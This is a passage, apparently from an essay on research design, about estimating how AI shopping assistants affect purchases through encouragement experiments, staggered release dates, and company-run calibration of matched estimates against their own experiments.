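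With the same standard deviation as before, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 5.5 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take more than 25,000 volunteers. The lesson must also affect purchases only by getting people to use the assistant, so it shouldn't include tips on saving money. Even then, the result would apply only to people whom the lesson persuades to use the assistant.

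Outsiders can also watch for release dates that companies set, as the Change.org researchers did, and record behaviour in places that will get a feature late. This costs less, but it limits them to the features and dates that companies provide.

Asking a company to calibrate matched estimates against its own experiments might be easier than asking for its data. Alibaba and the shopping platform already have experiments in which some people with access used an assistant and others didn't. An outside researcher could write the matching procedure in advance, and the company could run it on those records and publish the gap between the matched and experimental estimates without releasing anyone's purchases or chats. A regulator could ask the same of a company that advertises its assistant's effect on sales.
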